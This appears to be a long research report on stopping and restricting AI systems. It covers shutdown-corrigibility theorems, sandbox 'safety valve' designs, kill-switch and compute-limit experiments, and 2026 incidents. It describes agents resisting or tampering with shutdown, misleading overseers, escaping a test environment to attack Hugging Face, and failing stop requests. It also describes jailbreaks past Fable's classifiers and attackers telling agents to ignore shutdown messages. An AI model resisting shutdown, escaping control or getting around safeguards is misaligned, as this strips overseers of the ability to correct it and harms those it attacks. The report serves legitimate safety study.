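- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these conditions, the only safe agent is one with no preference about whether it is shut down. An agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will reliably try to get it pressed.

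Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will usually have a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that the agent either prefers one of two options or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to interfere with the button.

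A useful agent should be willing to give up a small gain now for a larger one later, such as 50 facts at the first step for 101 at the second. Thornley proves in the third theorem that such a patient agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to control the button. A developer could train an impatient agent, but it would be bad at any task that requires planning.

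Thornley doubts that training the agent to dislike tampering with the button would reliably prevent tampering. An agent trained not to block access to the button might still mislead the person about to press it, build a decoy, or get another agent to interfere. Even a general aversion to tampering might be too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

Thorstad replies that these theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing could do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would take the request into account. Such an agent would not be indifferent to tampering after a request, so Thornley's first theorem would not apply to it.

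This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions. But if the agent stops because it treats the request as evidence, it has to trust the judgment of the person asking, which raises the same difficulties as the Off-Switch Game. If it stops because it respects requests, developers need to know that this respect is strong enough to hold in situations they haven't tested.

### Giving the agent incomplete preferences

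Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but would have no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with three.

An agent with a gap in its preferences has no preference between a short run and a long one, even after one fact is added to the long run. If it found the two runs equally good, the added fact would make it prefer the long one and give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley argues that an agent with such a gap would try to do well however long it ran, while ignoring how its actions affected the length of the run. It could therefore remain useful without using resources to resist shutdown.

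Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents towards this pattern in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to extend the game. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible for each length of game. Thorstad objects that judging each length separately hides a loss in total coins. If the short game offers one coin and the extended game two, an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects two, while an agent that is neutral about length extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the extended game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins.

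How much this matters depends on the job. The loss could be serious for a survey robot that has to save its battery to finish its route. A coding agent might lose very little, because people decide how long it runs and can restart it if it stops too early.

### Putting deference above the task

Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals instead of combining them in a single reward. In order of priority, they are deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on the higher goals are large enough that success at the task can't make up for disobedience.

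For example, if the task reward ranges from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, weights of 21 on low impact, 22 on truthfulness and 43 on deference can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting then loses 86 points on deference and can gain at most 85 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined.

The agent therefore always waits for approval, even for harmless actions, although the purpose of this strict rule is to make it accept shutdown. If each edit to a program counted as an action, a coding agent built this way would need approval for every edit. Approval also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good. His guarantee of a net benefit assumes a vigilant person who stops the agent whenever its action would do more harm than shutting it down.

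Nayebi extends the guarantee to tasks with many steps and to goals that the agent has learned imperfectly, but only under demanding conditions. One is that each of three safety margins must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights of the goals, where γ is the agent's discount factor. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the weight on that goal, and the combined weights are more than four times that weight because three other goals have larger weights. The condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, meaning that the agent values a reward one step later at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Thornley's trade-off between patience and accepting shutdown therefore applies to this design too.

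The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever misbehave, although it is feasible to check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. An operator would still want a switch that does not depend on the agent's goals.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these approaches in an agent that is uncertain about what people want, has gaps in its preferences, and ranks its goals so strictly that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which is complete only when any other agents the agent has created have also stopped.

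### An agent that tries to shut itself down

Conitzer proposes an AI whose main goal is to be shut down, a design he calls a *shutdown safety valve*. This breaks the rule that a corrigible agent should not seek its own shutdown. Earlier researchers had described agents that shut down as soon as they could. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such agents fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer makes shutdown difficult to reach and gives the AI useful work as a secondary goal.

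The AI runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The outer one is as secure as possible, but the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any AI with a worrying ability can escape from it and switch itself off using an off-switch just outside. For example, if the operators are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down if the AI visits it. An AI that can't escape the inner sandbox does its assigned work.

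Conitzer shows informally that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold. Every dangerous ability must come after a lesser ability that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test an AI at that lesser level before building a stronger one. That AI must escape and press the button immediately, and developers must then stop building stronger systems.

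The main objection is that people would have to anticipate every dangerous ability and then accept the shutdown when the valve worked. A company whose product kept shutting itself down would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the shutdowns stopped, which would defeat the valve's purpose. Conitzer raises this problem himself and notes that other safety methods based on shutdown share it.

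The design could also make an AI less useful. The AI might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down, although Conitzer thinks developers could set its incentives so that it soon does better by giving up the search and working. It would be worse if an AI worked well for years and then found a way to shut itself down after people had come to depend on it. To prevent this, he suggests providing ways to shut down that an AI would either find immediately or never find.

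### How much usefulness is at stake

In some of these results, an agent can accept shutdown without becoming less useful. Interruptions don't affect what a Q-learning agent learns in the long run, and in the Off-Switch Game a competent supervisor makes the agent more useful. An agent becomes less useful when it has to ask before every action, ignore the benefits of running for longer, or plan less far ahead. A switch that the agent can't affect avoids these losses, but preventing a capable agent from affecting it may require limits on the agent's tools and access.

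The earlier cost example gives a rough idea of how large a loss would be acceptable. Against slow harm, the switch's yearly cost could rise from 5 to 27 before the limit became cheaper. If the switch worked 80% of the time because of one of these designs, the design could reduce the system's value by up to 22% before the limit became the better choice. Thorstad's coin example shows that the loss can be much larger when running for longer is very valuable, but it doesn't estimate the loss for a typical commercial system.

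The theorems also don't show whether real models fit their assumptions. Nobody can tell from a language model's weights how patient it is, whether its preferences are complete, or how far it trusts its supervisor. Researchers can test whether models stop when told to, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn ordinary agent runs into such tests.

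## Experiments on halting and slowing running models

KillBench, the benchmark in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, measures how often a message on a web page halts an agent that is carrying out a harmful task. Its developers first posted it in November 2025 and have since revised it. It tests external rather than internal switches because a website's owner can control what a stranger's agent reads there but can't alter the agent itself.

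### Halting an agent with a message

The agents browse seven test websites and receive 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment, collecting personal details and scanning a site for security holes. The researchers worded the requests using ten known methods of getting past a model's refusals. They then put one of four kinds of message on the second page each agent opened: a handwritten instruction, a legal notice, a string of characters optimised on another model, or a text found by an automated search.

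A run counts as a success only if the agent stops as soon as it reads the message, before it does anything harmful. The main score leaves out runs in which the model had already refused on its own, which some models do far more often than others. With no message on the page, GPT-5.2 continued to the end on 38% of the harmful requests and Gemma 4 on 99.5%.

| Message | Harmful runs halted (average across models and set-ups) | Legitimate tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
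|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.7% |
| Text from automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten instruction | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Success rates varied widely by model, averaging 46% for GPT-5.2, 26% for Qwen 3.6 and 9% for Gemma 4 over the four messages. The highest single result was 98%, for a Grok 4.3 agent that also looked at images of the pages. Success rates varied less by type of task, with averages ranging from 26% for misinformation to 35% for collecting personal details.

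In the earlier cost example, a switch had to work at least 56% of the time to do better than the limit, even against slow harm. No message reaches that rate on average, although some do with particular models. Closing an account or cutting the power might work far more reliably, but KillBench doesn't measure either.

The messages also halted harmless agents. The best one cut GPT-5.2's success on legitimate tasks from 79% to 22%, and the handwritten instruction stopped nearly all legitimate work. Displaying such a message permanently on a website would, like a limit, hinder legitimate work every day. The paper suggests displaying it only on sensitive pages, such as payment or account settings pages.

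An attacker can also tell an agent in advance to ignore shutdown messages. When the researchers gave agents standing instructions to do so, the success rate of the best message fell to 16% and that of the handwritten instruction to 8%. KillBench doesn't show how an agent would behave if its operator had trained it to disregard the exact message, or had filtered the message out before the agent read it. The researchers ensured that every agent received the message, so their figures are an upper limit on what a website owner could expect. They also ran each combination only once.

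In other tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. *ShutdownMod* tested seven current models on two sets of software tasks. Four of them failed to comply with stop requests at most 1.1% of the time on either set, while the worst failed to comply 11.7% of the time on one set. The comparison includes no older generation of models.

### What agents achieve on a smaller budget

A limit on how much compute a running model can use doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Evaluators routinely impose such limits to keep their tests affordable. They cap an agent's working time, spending, or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). When they report success at several caps, readers can see how much ability a limit removes.

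*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives an agent the code of an open-source project with a security flaw. The agent has to find a flaw, write an input that crashes the program, and repair the code without breaking anything else. The table shows the percentage of 615 tasks that each of four models from late 2025 completed at each budget.

| Model | 30 min | 60 min | 90 min | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
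| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.3 | 15.3 | 20.7 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Opus 4.5, which had no spending cap in the timed tests, was still improving quickly at 90 minutes, so a tighter time limit would reduce what it could do. Sonnet 4.5 had done nearly everything it could within 30 minutes, so cutting its time by two-thirds lowers its score by only one percentage point. The later Opus 4.6 completed 38% of a larger set of tasks with a $10 cap and 63% without one.

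Unlike a cap on the total, throttling reduces what an agent completes only if something else ends the run, such as a deadline or a kill switch. At half speed with no time limit, the agent completes the same tasks later. If the run were stopped after 60 minutes, Opus 4.5 would have completed 23% of the tasks at full speed. At half speed, it would have done about 30 minutes' work and completed 14%. The same slowdown would lower Sonnet 4.5's figure only from 10.6% to 9.6%. These estimates are rough, because slowing the model doesn't slow the programs it runs.

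Stopping Opus 4.5 after 30 minutes at full speed would also leave it at 14%. Halving the speed is as effective here as halving the response time, because either one halves the work the agent does before the stop.

### Where a limit removes ability

Even on one kind of task, success can rise steeply at small token budgets and hardly at all at large ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets than usual. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points, so a 16-million-token limit would barely reduce these agents' success. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks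 by about 25%. A 1-million-token limit would therefore reduce performance considerably.

Cybersecurity tasks show less sign of levelling off. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. The study gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. This is a gain of roughly 5.4 percentage points per doubling, so halving the larger budget would lower success only to about 25%. A limit would have to cut the budget much further to remove most of the ability. Price alone is unlikely to restrict use that much, because an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average.

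Tight budgets cut off long tasks first. AISI estimated that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rose to about 14 hours. A token limit might therefore obstruct a long, complicated attack without affecting short jobs, but it would also cut off some work that looks easy. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that 6.7% of the coding tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

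A limit would be more attractive if it removed more harmful ability than useful ability. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested this by applying an $0.80 cap to completed runs of two kinds: attack challenges from the Cybench benchmark and investigations of past break-ins. The cap lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on attacks from 74% to 56%, but its investigation score only from 94% to 91%. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, falling from 94% to 91.5% on attacks and from 81% to 74% on investigations. The same cap would therefore favour defenders if everyone used Opus 4.8, but attackers if everyone used GPT-5.5.

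The cap may also affect real investigations more than it affected the investigation scores. The questions have been public for years, and Opus 4.8 earned half of the points without access to any evidence.

An agent that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often exhausted its budget on Cybench tasks it failed, but raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. According to AISI, newer models generally gain more from a larger budget, so a limit that only delays today's model may make its successor substantially less capable.

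### How agents respond to a deadline

Estimating the effect of a time limit from runs that had longer to finish can exaggerate it. In *CheckerBench* (2026), agents had a 50-minute limit to write programs that search code for a particular type of flaw. They had completed 7% of the tasks after 10 minutes, 26% after 30 and 32% after 50. Agents given only 10 minutes might have chosen a quicker method and completed more tasks in that time, but *CheckerBench* did not test shorter limits separately.

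Experiments that enforce different budgets avoid this problem, though the available ones are small. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model capped at 115,000 output tokens built a working simulation in only 1 of 48 runs, because it used up its allowance before writing anything. On two of the tasks, doubling the cap raised successes from 1 in 8 runs to 4 in 4. The instructions in the later runs still gave the old cap, so the improvement came from the extra tokens and not from the model planning for a larger budget.

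In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write physics simulations for graphics chips. Halving the time hardly affected whether the programs were correct, but the share of Claude Opus's programs that ran at more than half the speed of a reference version fell from 66% to 54%. The stated deadline seems to have mattered more than any shortage of time, because agents given the full time typically used only about half of it. Opus apparently put less effort into improving its programs when the deadline was shorter. A limit can therefore lower the quality of work that still passes every test for correctness, and a company that counts only completed tasks would underestimate this effect.

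### How people use approval and interruption

Approval rules also depend on how carefully people use them. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its use when it asked for approval of every action by default. New users turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

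Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Experienced users had partly replaced an autonomy limit with something closer to a kill switch, but few of their interruptions seem to have been emergencies. The most common reason (32%) was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

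People may find it difficult to interrupt an agent in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, leaving little time to notice and stop a mistake. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long.

People who leave approval requests turned on may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early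 in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated checker, which Anthropic now uses in place of most approval requests, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%.

These figures greatly change the earlier cost example, which assumed that the limit prevented 60% of incidents and cost 15 a year. If human approval prevented only 13.6%, the expected yearly cost would be about 101, slightly worse than having no control. If the checker prevented 89%, the cost would be about 26, better than the kill switch's 33 even when harm is slow. These estimates assume that every incident requires one dangerous command and that the checker performs as well in real use as it did in the study.

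That result warrants caution because Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. An engineer whose own customer database is at risk might look more carefully. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. But users chose the mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

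People might pay more attention if they were asked for approval less often. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. Users probably rejected some plans over taste, not danger, but the rejections suggest that people read a request when it covers an important decision.

### An experiment that would compare a stop with a limit

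None of these experiments compares a stop with a limit on the same agents and task, and no such comparison has turned up elsewhere. KillBench tests only stops. The budget studies test limits but not attempts to detect and halt harm, and Anthropic compared two ways of enforcing an approval rule.

Researchers could compare shutdown and restriction directly using the earlier example of the coding agent that deletes customer records by mistake. They would give agents ordinary maintenance jobs on an isolated copy of a database and plant a misleading instruction in some of the jobs. The deletions would take hours in some runs and seconds in others. Each run would be randomly assigned to one of five conditions: no control, a switch that cuts off the agent's credentials, a slower running speed, human approval for deletions, or a switch combined with one of the limits.

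People would have to operate the controls under realistic conditions. If the researchers triggered the switch at a fixed moment, they would leave out the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to act, which can be most of the response time. Staff should instead watch alerts that include false alarms and decide when to stop an agent. Reviewers should have handled dozens of harmless requests before a dangerous one arrives. Some of the agents should have instructions to finish the job despite the controls, since preparation made such a difference in KillBench.

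The researchers would also need to compare controls that reduce legitimate work by the same amount, because any limit can prevent all harm if it is strict enough to prevent all work. They could adjust the switch and the limits until each reduced legitimate work by, say, 5% (the switch through false alarms, the limits through delays), and then count the records lost under each.

Such an experiment need not be very large. If serious harm occurred in 28% of runs with a kill switch and 40% of runs with a compute limit, about 250 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $10 a run, the computing for each control would cost about $2,500, probably much less than paying people to watch the alerts.

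## AI systems stopped or restricted in 2026

Without such an experiment, the closest substitute is to look at systems that people have stopped or restricted. Four cases from 2026 involved very different controls. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government order. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Utah allowed an AI to prescribe acne treatments under supervision that loosens in stages. OpenAI was running agents in an isolated test environment, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face.

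| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Waymo | Utah acne pilot | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported way round Fable's safeguards | Cars entering freeway work zones | A new service, with no known harm | Agents escaping a test environment |
| Control | A ban on foreign users, which became a full stop | A ban from one type of road | A doctor's approval, relaxed in stages | Isolation, then stopping the test runs |
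| Speed | Same day | Same week as the latest incidents | In place from the start | OpenAI noticed after 11 days |
| Who lost what | All users lost both models | Passengers lost faster routes | Doctors spend time on reviews | Hugging Face lost private data, and OpenAI delayed research |
| What ended it | A new safety filter and a deal with the government | Nothing until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem | Each stage ends at a set number of patients | Hugging Face cut the agents off |

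### How a ban on foreign users became a full stop

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable was for the general public, while Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos is better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards are meant to keep that ability away from the public.

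The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that look like dangerous hacking. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. The classifiers therefore limit what the model will do for the public, and the blocking of harmless requests is a continuing drawback of that limit.

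By June 12, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed these safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

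The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced the same evening that it was cutting off everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had limited who could use the models, not ordered a general shutdown. The limit led to a full shutdown because Anthropic couldn't apply it to some users without applying it to all of them.

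On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos to selected US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user receives a notice.

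Stopping the models took hours, but restarting them took nearly three weeks because Anthropic had to build a fix and get the government to accept it.

### The dispute over the order

The government gave few public reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which cited national security. According to Bove, the administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models by finding prompts that get past the safeguards. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

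The argument for acting quickly is reasonable. Only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so someone who gets past them might gain far more than the first demonstration suggests. On June 12, the government could not be sure how far the Amazon technique would reach. A cyberattack might also happen too fast for a later shutdown to help.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model resist every jailbreak, so the same standard would essentially halt all new frontier model releases. It said the government should be able to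 block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's best argument comes from its later tests, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did not stop anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

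The government lifted the controls after Anthropic used a classifier to block a single technique, which suggests that officials had come to see the problem as narrow. But Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks, so the classifier may have been only part of the reason.

### What the stop cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its other models, including Opus 4.8, so most of them lost only the advantages Fable had over those models. Businesses that had built Fable into their own software had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool that called the model and, before switching, to check whether customer contracts, data rules or validation procedures required a new review.

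The organisations using Mythos to secure software lost their best tool for two weeks. Any flaws they would have repaired in that time stayed open longer, so a stop intended to prevent cyberattacks may also have helped some attackers. None of the accounts contains an estimate of how many repairs the stop delayed.

Other developers' models were still available while Fable was offline. Of these, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the best score on a test of multi-week tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. A government that stops one company's model may therefore send users to a foreign competitor whose safeguards are different, or to one whose safeguards the government can't influence.

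The June stop may also have affected customers' trust, because it showed them that a government could take a model away on a Friday evening. Greenberg Traurig told companies to prepare for controls on other models, and Bove noted that the risk of another government shutdown could hinder Anthropic's plan to go public. These concerns fit Castro's objection to government switches better than Mark Beall's comparison with car brakes, although nobody has shown that customers bought less.

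Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't give a rate. Fable was unavailable for nearly 19 days, or about 5% of a year. If the classifier wrongly sent 5% of requests to Opus 4.8, it would move as much work to the weaker model in a year as the stop did. Even a modest false-alarm rate could therefore eventually move more work to a weaker model than a shutdown does, though this comparison leaves out the disruption of losing a model without warning.

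### Whether a finer control would have been enough

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept both models, but every foreign user would still have lost them. Anthropic would also have needed to collect identity documents from a vast number of people beforehand. Checking individual accounts wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company's internal tools and agents can pass on requests from foreign employees, so business customers would have needed their own checks. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model, since American criminals would have kept access.

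A list of approved organisations would have been quicker. The government accepted one for Mythos after two weeks, and Anthropic already had a group of trusted partners when the order arrived. If officials had approved the American partners on the first day, much of the defensive work could have continued, although this would not have helped Fable's public users.

Blocking only the function that worried the government would have matched the complaint best. Anthropic needed time to train a precise classifier, but it might have started with a crude one that redirected every request to find flaws in code to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have noticed the change, because finding flaws is a large part of their work, but it would not have affected people using Fable to draft a letter or analyse a spreadsheet.

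This approach relies on the same kind of safeguard that the Amazon researchers had defeated. Tom's Hardware points out that the new classifier recognises a request but does not remove the ability behind it, and that a filter for one known technique does not stop undiscovered ones. Shutting the system off protects against both problems for as long as it stays off.

If the government was worried about the reported technique, a narrower restriction would probably have been enough. A full stop made more sense if it was worried about unknown techniques, but then it is hard to see why a filter for the known one should have ended the stop. Either way, the stop seems to have lasted longer than was justified, unless officials had evidence they have not made public.

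All of these alternatives needed preparation. Congressman Lieu complained that the government had nothing between inaction and full shutdown, which was true in practice because the two sides had not agreed on an intermediate step in advance. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to score jailbreaks by how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could discover them. Anthropic says it would begin deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

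The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same thing. But Anthropic established this by testing other models, and a government deciding in the first few hours might not have those results. An agreed scale would help most if it also specified a temporary response to jailbreaks that nobody has had time to score.

### Waymo's ban from freeways

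On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used an existing power to restrict part of Waymo's service. It changed the company's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways while still allowing them to carry passengers in cities.

Waymo restricted its own service in May 2026, pausing freeway rides after several of its cars drove onto closed sections of road. It had opened those rides to the public in November 2025. It then recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix the problem. By that time there had been at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that the company began bringing freeway rides back on July 29, first in Phoenix.

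Fifteen weeks later, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and in the same week another appeared to try to get past police officers who were holding back traffic. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said that the repeated incidents posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The incidents had continued despite restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar ones on May 18.

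The DMV acted within days of the latest incidents but about six months after the first ones it cited. Earlier, milder measures had let the service continue while Waymo worked on a fix, which meant that the fix failed on roads where people were working. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company's reply that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The danger may have been small or the crews may have been lucky, and there were too few incidents to tell which.

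Waymo's passengers lost much less than Fable's users did. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's cars continued to run on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Many trips that would have used a freeway can take city streets instead, although some will take much longer. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require. It had offered freeway rides in only five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

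A restriction can also make roads more dangerous if people switch to something less safe. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If the same gap held on freeways, every million miles shifted from Waymo to human drivers would add about 2.8 crashes. However, the study's averages may not apply to freeways, and they are weak evidence about work zones. A car that hit a group of road workers could do more harm than many ordinary collisions, so the ban could be justified even if it slightly increased total crashes.

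The DMV says it will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. This gives the company a clearer goal than Anthropic had on June 12, when the government's letter didn't explain what was wrong. Waymo also plans to continue freeway tests with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), so it can keep collecting evidence. A ban on all testing would have made it harder for the company to show that a repair worked.

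California has an even narrower control for emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless cars to leave a designated area and stay out until the incident there is over. Companies whose cars don't comply may face permit restrictions or suspension. A similar system might keep cars out of road works without relying on them to recognise cones, provided crews reported every closure accurately and in time. If it worked, Waymo could resume carrying passengers on freeways.

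### Utah's prescribing pilots

In Utah, the restrictions came before any known harm, and the state planned from the start to relax them. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that the state had allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

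These numbers can rule out a high rate of mistakes but not a low one. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in every 1,000. There is about a 10% chance of a serious mistake among the first 100 patients, and a 39% chance among the first 500. The doctors would probably see none, and the supervision would loosen as planned. Even if they checked all 500 cases perfectly and found no serious mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about six in 1,000.

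Nolla's AI for acne can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and this restriction stays in place after doctors stop approving each prescription. A mistake with one of these treatments should usually do less harm than a mistake with a drug such as a blood thinner. The short list may therefore protect patients more in the long run than the doctors' approval does.

After the hundredth patient, a doctor can no longer prevent a bad prescription, only discover it and try to withdraw it. Patients then depend on response time, as they would with a kill switch. With weekly samples, a patient could use the wrong treatment for days before anyone had a chance to notice.

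Utah's older pilot allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, and that doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says the threshold is 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second version would be much safer for people on less common drugs, since the first 250 patients might include hardly any of them.

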